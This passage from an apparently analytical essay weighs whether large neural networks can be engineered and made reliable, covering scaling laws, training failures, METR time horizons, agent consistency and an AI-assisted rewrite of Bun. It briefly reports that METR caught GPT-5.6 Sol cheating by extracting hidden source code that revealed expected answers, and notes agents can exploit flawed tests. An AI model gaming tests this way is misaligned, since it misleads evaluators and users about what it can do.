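Training uses gradient descent, which calculates a direction of improvement before changing the parameters, unlike the random changes in McNerney's model. The first section's example was L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3, so L is 8. The gradient is 4 for a and 2 for b. Gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.01, a falls to 1.96 and b falls to 2.98, which reduces L to 7.8008.

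Each gradient measures the effect of changing one parameter while the other stays fixed, but both changed. If the two effects simply added up, L would have fallen by (4 × 0.04) + (2 × 0.02) = 0.2. It fell by 0.1992. The interaction between a and b accounts for the missing 0.0008, which is tiny because it is the product of two small changes. With a learning rate of 1, the same calculation would predict a fall of 20, but the real fall would be 12. Training therefore handles interactions among billions of weights by changing the weights only slightly at each step, so nobody has to know what the interactions are.

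Finding the direction also takes little computation. A method called backpropagation works backwards from the loss to find the gradients of all the weights together, using about twice the computation of running the network forwards. Testing one weight at a time in a network with ten billion weights would take ten billion runs. Random guessing isn't much better, because in a network of that size a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss by about 1/100,000 as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and half the time it increases the loss. Someone who kept only the steps that reduced the loss would need roughly 250,000 attempts to match one step of gradient descent.

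The gradient shows how to change a network's weights to lower its loss, so training isn't random trial and error, and engineers can set the weights without understanding what each part of the network does. But the gradient applies only to a particular network and particular data. Engineers usually have no gradient for deciding whether to add layers or include more computer code in the training text.

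### What people still find by experiment

Trial and error is a fair description of how those decisions are made. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that experiments now cost more than the final training run in the development of a model. As an example of how slow the process can be, it notes that researchers took years to settle whether a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale activations to keep them from growing or shrinking too much, should come before or after the main processing blocks. There are only a few places to put these layers, so a decent theory of transformers would presumably have answered the question quickly.

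Lourie's team ran fair comparisons of carefully tuned small models at several sizes and found from the trend that putting normalization first works better as models grow. They did this without a theory of what any model had learned. Engineers now make many of their decisions this way.

### Steering by averages

A mistake in a run that costs a hundred million dollars is painful, so engineers try to predict the result from cheaper runs. They use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, data or computing power. In the best-known example, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula for the loss L:

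L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited number of parameters and a limited amount of data.

The formula has the right shape, but the published numbers were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Hoffmann's team had also rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which sounds harmless but inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a hundred billion tokens. The corrected version is:

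L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Gopher, an earlier model, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132, for a predicted loss of 2.000. Hoffmann's team used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, but trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is higher, at 0.081, but its data penalty is lower, at 0.075, so its predicted loss is 1.974. That is equivalent to guessing at random among 7.2 tokens, compared with 7.4 for Gopher. Although this difference is small, Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, at a quarter of the size.

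Gopher's builders followed a 2020 scaling law, which recommended using a tenfold increase in computing to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to fitting the law on models at an early stage of training. As a result, companies spent a couple of years building models that were too large for their data. People who rely on a regularity they can't explain may be unable to tell that it is wrong until someone measures it again.

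They can protect themselves by measuring it in several ways. The faulty version of the 2022 formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter. But Hoffmann's team had two other methods, which both pointed to about 20, and they trained Chinchilla at 20. Besiroglu's corrected formula also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice survives various changes to the analysis, although *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that such fits are generally fragile and that papers often leave out details needed to repeat them. (Twenty is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss out of a fixed training budget. Companies often train a smaller model on far more data, because it is cheaper to run afterwards.)

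OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the most impressive prediction. OpenAI fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. The company says it made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and that it was highly accurate. Outsiders can't check this, but premise 3 suggests such a prediction should be impossible, since nobody could have explained what the finished network would be doing.

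A scaling law is a tractable theory of a whole family of models, averaged over a huge amount of text. In the same way, an insurer can predict how many of its million customers will die next year without knowing which ones. That prediction is enough to run an insurance company, but it is of little use to any particular customer.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

To follow the predicted curve, a large model also needs good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. A company can't try hundreds of combinations on its biggest model, so it would like to find the best combination on a small model and copy it. In the usual design this often fails, because the best learning rate changes with the width of the network.

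*Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains the problem with a very simple network. It multiplies its input by each number in a list U, multiplies the results by the matching numbers in a list V, and adds everything up. Both lists have n random entries, some positive and some negative, so the products largely cancel out. The first training step adds a multiple of U to V, so the output now includes a multiple of the sum of the squares of U's n entries, which can't cancel because none of them are negative. If n goes from 256 to 8,192, this part of the output gets 32 times bigger, and a learning rate that suited the small network makes training the large one unstable.

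The solution, called maximal update parametrization, scales the starting weights and the learning rates according to width. In this example, it divides the learning rate for V by n, which exactly offsets the growth of the sum. Each step then has about the same effect at any width, and the best settings stay roughly the same. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training it. But settings that prevent a model from memorising its data don't carry over, and the theory covers only width, so support for copying settings between networks of different depth comes from experiments.

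Worden called current practice "cookery", but this is a mathematical theory of how training behaves, not a recipe that someone stumbled on. It gave a useful prediction about networks nobody had built. Engineers can have a good theory of training even when they have hardly any theory of the networks it produces.

Tuning may even get easier as models grow. In small models, Lourie and colleagues couldn't see any scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per size, and needed 256 for an accurate one, because small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of random combinations came close to the best result, so finding a good one would take 13 tries on average. At 134 million parameters, 28% did, so it would take fewer than four. The number of settings that effectively mattered also fell, towards one. Premise 4 is that the difficulties get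 worse as models grow, but in these experiments tuning got easier. These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, though, and the results are about settings for a fixed dataset. Lourie's team expects that choosing the data will need other methods.

In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that people now have to specify more than they used to, if you include curating data, designing rewards, safety tuning and evaluation. He doesn't measure this, but it is probably true, and it doesn't contradict Lourie's results, which cover only the first stage of training. The increase isn't good evidence that larger networks are harder to engineer, because a model that writes contracts, software and stories needs more testing than one that sorts spam, whatever its size.

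### Loss is easier to predict than ability

A model's abilities matter more to its users than its loss, and they are much harder to predict. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict. On one test, for example, models had been doing worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

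In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found a simple cause for part of the difficulty in predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The right answer has become twice as likely, as a falling loss would suggest, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, you also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

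They measured how much this matters on a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the correlation was that high for only 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

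Performance on specific tasks often doesn't improve predictably as models grow. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The experimental setup also matters. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different model designs and a different number of answer options.

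More recent work is a bit more encouraging. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes, trained on differently prepared data, fall on a single curve when you plot their abilities against their loss. But its curves average over several tests, and averages are usually easier to predict than individual results. For maths and programming, it measures the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, not whether the model can solve the problem.

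Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to forecast how often a model would actually solve school maths problems. They could do it from computing power if the largest model they had already tested used at least about a hundredth of the target's computing. With only smaller models, the forecasts were unreliable. They also varied k, the number of attempts a model gets at each problem, and fitted

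−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/Cᵅ

where C is computing power and the other letters are constants that depend on k. With one attempt, E₀ was about 2, which means that the pass rate would never exceed e⁻², or about 14%, however much computing anyone used. With a few hundred attempts, E₀ was practically zero and there was no ceiling.

The ceiling on this curve applied to one family of models and one way of training them. Those models looked capable but unreliable, but the curve couldn't show that the limit was permanent. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on the same set of problems, although OpenAI had included some of that set's training examples in GPT-4's training data and gave the model worked examples in the prompt. Scaling laws predict the results of doing more of the same thing, so they can't rule out a better method.

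Forecasts within a single training run are easier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses trends in early versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict how it will perform after about four times as much training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports some success at predicting when an ability will suddenly appear, in 466 runs of toy networks, but simple warning signs raised false alarms, and a forecasting method calibrated in one setting didn't carry over to others. Later training makes forecasting harder still, because models that used similar amounts of computing can end up with quite different abilities, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out.

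Engineers can therefore predict with fair confidence that a bigger model will be better on average, but not what it will be able to do. This hardly slows them down, since they can build the model and test it. It is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know before the model is built whether it will have a dangerous ability.

### Keeping the machines running

Large models could also become too hard to build because thousands of processors have to work together for months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters. A single broken processor could force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, the training run stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

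Meta regularly saved the model's progress and made it quicker to diagnose faults and restart, so that each stop lost less work. The run spent over 90% of its time on useful training, so the average stop lost less than 17 minutes. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes another run that lost 56% of its time to failures. More recently, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance kept a run on 9,600 processors productive for 97% of three months. The company's own paper, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), treats finding and recovering from failures as routine.

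Training runs do become harder to keep going as clusters grow. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) gives a figure of over 3,000 interruptions a week for a cluster of 100,000 processors, or one every three and a half minutes. If each interruption restarted the entire job, the job might never make progress, so engineers have to replace the broken part while the rest keeps running. But the number of breakdowns depends on the number of machines, not on how intricately the model's weights interact, so a very large data centre for weather forecasting would have the same problem.

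Some faults are harder to notice because a processor produces a wrong number without reporting an error. Training may absorb the error like any other noise, or it may go badly off course. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared the same calculations on healthy machines and on machines that a production system had flagged as faulty. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that such errors can cause sudden spikes in the loss or permanently change the weights. They limited the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, protected the most vulnerable calculations while slowing training by less than 7%. Both teams used models with at most about 1.3 billion parameters, so their results don't establish that the problem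 is solved for the largest runs.

Loss spikes can also happen when the hardware is working properly. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the loss spiked about twenty times. The engineers went back to a version saved shortly before each spike, skipped a few hundred batches of data, and carried on. The skipped data didn't seem to be at fault, because it caused no spike when they trained on it from a different saved version of the model. The engineers could reliably fix the problem without being able to explain it, a possibility that premise 3 leaves out.

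Opacity matters more when a fault is subtle. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for some users over several weeks. The bugs were in the systems that run the finished model, not in its training. One sent requests to the wrong type of server, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third, in a compiler, could make the system miss the most likely next token. Engineers fixed all three by ordinary debugging, but Anthropic's tests had missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A slightly worse answer may also be normal variation in a language model's output, so it doesn't reveal a bug as clearly as a wrong payment from a payroll program does.

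### Steam, maize and beer

Engineers have made progress without a theory before. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented his much more efficient version in 1769, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the beginnings of thermodynamics until 1824. Before then, John Smeaton improved Newcomen's design by running a small experimental engine, changing one feature at a time, and using the results to build large ones. AI developers use scaling laws in a similar way, training small models to predict how larger ones will perform.

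Engineers did lose something by not having a theory. Carnot's work implies that no engine can turn more than 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₂ is the temperature of the heat source and T₁ is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. With steam at 180 °C, it is 31%. Engineers in Cornwall had already found that hotter, high-pressure steam saved fuel, so the formula mostly explained what they knew. But people could also have used it to rule out some designs. In the 1850s, John Ericsson fitted a ship with enormous hot-air engines, partly because he believed they could use the same heat over and over. The ship was disappointingly slow, and steam engines soon replaced the hot-air ones.

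Selective breeding gives premise 3 better support. In the eighteenth century, Robert Bakewell bred sheep that fattened much faster, long before anyone knew about genes. But American maize yields averaged roughly 26 bushels an acre from the 1860s to the 1930s, even though farmers kept saving seed from their best-looking ears. Farmers then switched to hybrids, which plant scientists had developed with the help of the new science of genetics. Yields are now around seven times higher, though fertiliser and machinery account for much of the increase.

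So progress by selection can stall for seventy years. It stalled for maize farmers because they selected for handsome ears, and an ear's looks turned out to be a poor guide to how much a field would produce. AI engineers have better measurements. The loss is easy to compute and falls predictably with more data and computing, and the gradient shows how to reduce it. Engineers are most like the farmers when they rely on a benchmark that doesn't reflect what users need.

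A harsher version of Worden's complaint about cookery is that large models are brewed rather than engineered. Developers choose the data and training settings, wait, and test the result. The comparison describes fairly well how a company finds out what its new model can do, but it is unfair to the parts of the process that engineers can calculate in advance.

The lack of understanding is also a less serious problem than it sounds. People brewed excellent beer for thousands of years without knowing that yeast was alive, but they couldn't stop some batches from going sour. In the 1870s Louis Pasteur traced the spoilage to unwanted microbes, and in 1883 Emil Hansen, at the Carlsberg brewery, found how to grow a pure strain of yeast. The best beer was probably no better afterwards, but brewers had to throw away far less beer.

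## Reliability: long tasks and systems assembled from models

When an AI system works through a long task, a mistake at one step can ruin everything after it. The simplest argument for a reliability limit starts from this fact and doesn't depend on what is inside the network.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%, but on a task of 1,000 steps it is back down to 37%. To have the same chance on a task ten times longer, the model must make a tenth as many errors per step.

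This assumes that every step is necessary, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects them. If errors cluster, more tasks have none. In the extreme case, where the model gets every step wrong in 1% of tasks and none wrong in the rest, it completes 99% of tasks.

The assumption about corrections matters even more. Suppose a check after each step catches every error, and the model then gets a second try. A step fails only if both tries fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. If the check catches only nine errors in ten, the chance is about 90%. Further retries barely improve on that, because the check missed nearly all the remaining errors. Retrying also helps less when a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If the check is perfect but the model has a 50% chance of repeating a mistake, it completes all 100 steps 61% of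 the time.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how success falls with the length of a task. It tests agents, which are models set up to work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their typical time as the length of each task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

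S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, β determines how steeply success falls, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. Both horizons measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

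The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of an isotope:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, then its horizon for a success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. Its 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times h, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h.

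High reliability is distant but achievable in this model, because halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. If horizons double every seven months, as they did when Ord was writing, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the lag is about two years.

### Why one model's horizons were so far apart

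Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, doesn't fit this pattern. METR (2026) estimated its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks at 4 hours and 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was only 27 minutes.

The likeliest explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of seven hours on 80% of tasks and only ten minutes on the other 20%. At 27 minutes, it succeeds on nearly all the easier tasks and few of the harder ones, for an overall rate of 80%. At 4 hours and 49 minutes, the overall rate is 50%. The failure rate is constant within every task, yet the mixture produces both of Claude's horizons. (Noise may also have contributed. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to 21.)

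Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but later came to a different view. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The constant λ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found a k of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task, and the effect is stronger for people.

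Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that such a curve can't distinguish a failure rate that falls during each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeated attempts at the same task can help tell them apart. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task are together as risky as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the two attempts are riskier, because both include the dangerous early part. In METR's data, repeated attempts succeed together more often than a constant rate would imply. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter, and a falling rate would make it shorter still.

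The evidence leans against Ord's newer view, at least for the five leading models in METR's older dataset. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao cautions that the pattern could mean either that the failure rate rises during a task or that the time people take is only a loose guide to a task's difficulty.

The second explanation has some direct support. Zhao cites a finding that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, more than the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Many of those tasks may have been far too easy or far too hard. But GPT-5 shows the same tendency on tasks close to its horizon. It solved around a third of them every time, failed a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

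A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. When an agent fails a task on every attempt, it lacks a capability, and retrying won't help. The agent is still unreliable for users, because they usually can't tell beforehand which tasks it will fail.

### How the horizons have grown

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but that both grew at about the same rate, doubling in 204 and 207 days. Growth has since sped up. METR's January 2026 estimates, based on a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2024 at 89 days.

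For reliability, the 80% horizon matters more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that METR's chart had reached four hours by early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. But if the chance of failure per minute is constant, a model with a four-hour horizon would fail a 15-minute task 1.4% of the time, compared with 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The real figure is probably higher, because some short tasks are unusually hard, but the drop is still large.

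This improvement may be hard to notice in everyday use. People give better models longer tasks, and if they always choose tasks near the model's limit, each new model will seem to fail as often as the last.

METR has warned against relying on its longest measurements. In January it noted that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and then put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to put an upper bound on its abilities. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

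By June, METR (2026) had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

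METR published a new set of measurements in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

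Ramez Naam thinks such charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal tasks, he estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's results would suggest. Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three or four times, probably because real work is much messier than a test with a clear goal and automatic scoring.

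Naam also says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. This is better evidence for a reliability limit than anything in METR's results, although it covers only a few months at one company.

Nobody has good estimates for much higher success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Fitted curves don't solve the problem either, because Hamilton's curve and METR's match the existing data about equally well, but Ord notes that one gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer than the other.

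### Doing the same thing twice

Boiten points out that when a system's output is partly random, one correct answer shows that it can be right, but not that it will be right often enough. The obvious remedy is to repeat the test, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model had five attempts at 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were.

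The researchers' main conclusion is that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen a lot. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents coped well with broken tools, but many failed when the researchers reworded an instruction, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Results varied even when the researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could. A busy server may add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding errors can eventually change a word in the output. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

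Inconsistency is a serious problem for anyone who lets an agent work unsupervised. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding on all five.

The overall scores, however, make progress look somewhat worse than it is. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that fails all five attempts gets a perfect 1, while one that succeeds on four gets 0.36. A model that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it becomes less reliable by this measure. That is reasonable if the aim is to separate reliability from capability, but most users would prefer a model that usually succeeds. Two-thirds of the overall consistency score depends on whether the agent takes similar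 steps and uses similar resources each time, so an agent can lose points for finding the right answer by different routes.

The overall score also leaves out safety, which the researchers report separately so that rare disasters aren't lost in an average. The newest models broke rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, far less often than older ones. The most common violation for every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

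### Made-up answers

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people. Respondents' most frequent concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. Worden's main evidence that networks are intrinsically unreliable was that the latest ones still hallucinate.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucinations partly on incentives. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the best score. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the guess was more than 75% likely to be right.

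OpenAI illustrated the difference with two of its 2025 models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it gave about a third as many wrong answers and nearly as many right ones. Ordinary questions are much easier, and newer models may behave differently, but the comparison shows that a network can get better at declining questions it would otherwise get wrong without anyone having a tractable theory of how it works.

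More recent evidence about confidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably, so when newer models give an answer 80% confidence, it is right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that is right 80% of the time could achieve this by giving every answer 80% confidence, which wouldn't help anyone find the wrong ones. Newer models were generally better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones in customer service tasks, but not on the GAIA benchmark, where some of the newest were worse.

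Boiten's forecast of "no foundational increase in reliability" looks wrong for failure rates on tasks with clear answers, which have fallen a lot at any given task length. His forecast has been more accurate about consistency. An agent that succeeds on one attempt still can't be relied on to succeed on the next, and its confidence is often a poor indicator of whether it has failed. Boiten could say that only a guarantee would count as foundational, but then he would be predicting a limit on what can be assured, which falling error rates could not refute.

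### Teams of models

Engineers can also divide a long task among several agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a tester. This looks like the modularity Boiten wants, since each agent has its own job and people can read the messages between them. But the results have often been disappointing.

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems at work, from seven software frameworks, for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They identified 14 kinds of failure, which *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. An agent may ignore its assigned role, repeat finished work, forget earlier messages, or approve a result without testing it properly.

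An earlier version of the study covered 150 tasks and five frameworks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the teams still tended to do worse than single agents, and that clearer roles and better coordination weren't enough to fix this. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models wouldn't be enough either, because even a group of very capable people can fail badly if it is poorly organised.

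Dividing a system into parts therefore isn't enough to make it reliable. An agent told that "the login page is finished" can't rely on that message the way a programmer relies on a verified component. The causes of failure also interact, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for a single failure.

Whether extra agents help depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the previous ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Dividing dependent steps among agents creates more places where information can get lost.

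*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes using extra agents for redundancy instead, giving several of them the same small step and comparing their answers. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 0.7% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.1%. But voting can't correct errors that all the agents make together. If 2% of questions mislead every agent, the error rate can't fall below 2% however many agents vote. METR's finding that repeated attempts usually succeed or fail together suggests that copies of one model share many of their weaknesses, so voting among them will help less than it would if their errors were independent.

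### Half a million lines of code

Outside checks can do much more. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript software, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. He was tired of worrying about crashes and wanted the guarantees of Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In an extract in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it.

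Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he did much of the rewrite with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours preparing with Claude before it wrote any code. Willison (2026) calls the project an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering, with trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for faults in the new code. The rewrite took well under two months.

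If a model made a mistake in only one line out of every 10,000, a program of this size would still contain about 54 mistakes, and the chance of having none would be effectively zero. Sumner's success therefore can't have depended on the model getting everything right. A project like this would be practically impossible without tests. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and the model can then fix it and run the test again, so with good tests the 54 mistakes would require roughly 54 repairs.

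A rewrite of a program is also unusually easy to check. The old version shows what the new one should do, and most of Bun's tests are in JavaScript or a closely related language, so they don't depend on which language Bun is written in. The Rust compiler also catches certain mistakes, even if nobody has written a test for them. An agent that exploits flaws in the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's, could still get a broken program through, so it makes sense to have reviewers as well.

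Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June 2026. Sumner says it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model, so he has an interest in the project looking good. Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs of the new version. His finding confirms that Anthropic trusts the rewrite enough to ship it, but not that the rewrite has fewer bugs than the original.

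Much other work has no old version to compare with and no compiler to reject mistakes. In one of the tasks in METR's November update, AI models had to design a new test of AI abilities. METR's researchers considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

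## Assurance: what can be shown about a system that is tested only as a whole

Sumner could check his rewrite against the old program as he went, but a company deciding whether to release a new model needs evidence about how it will handle tasks nobody has given it yet. Boiten thinks nobody can get enough of this evidence for a neural network, because tests of the finished system cover only a tiny fraction of the tasks it could be given. He concludes that professionals should avoid neural networks in any serious application.

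### Which objections are special to networks

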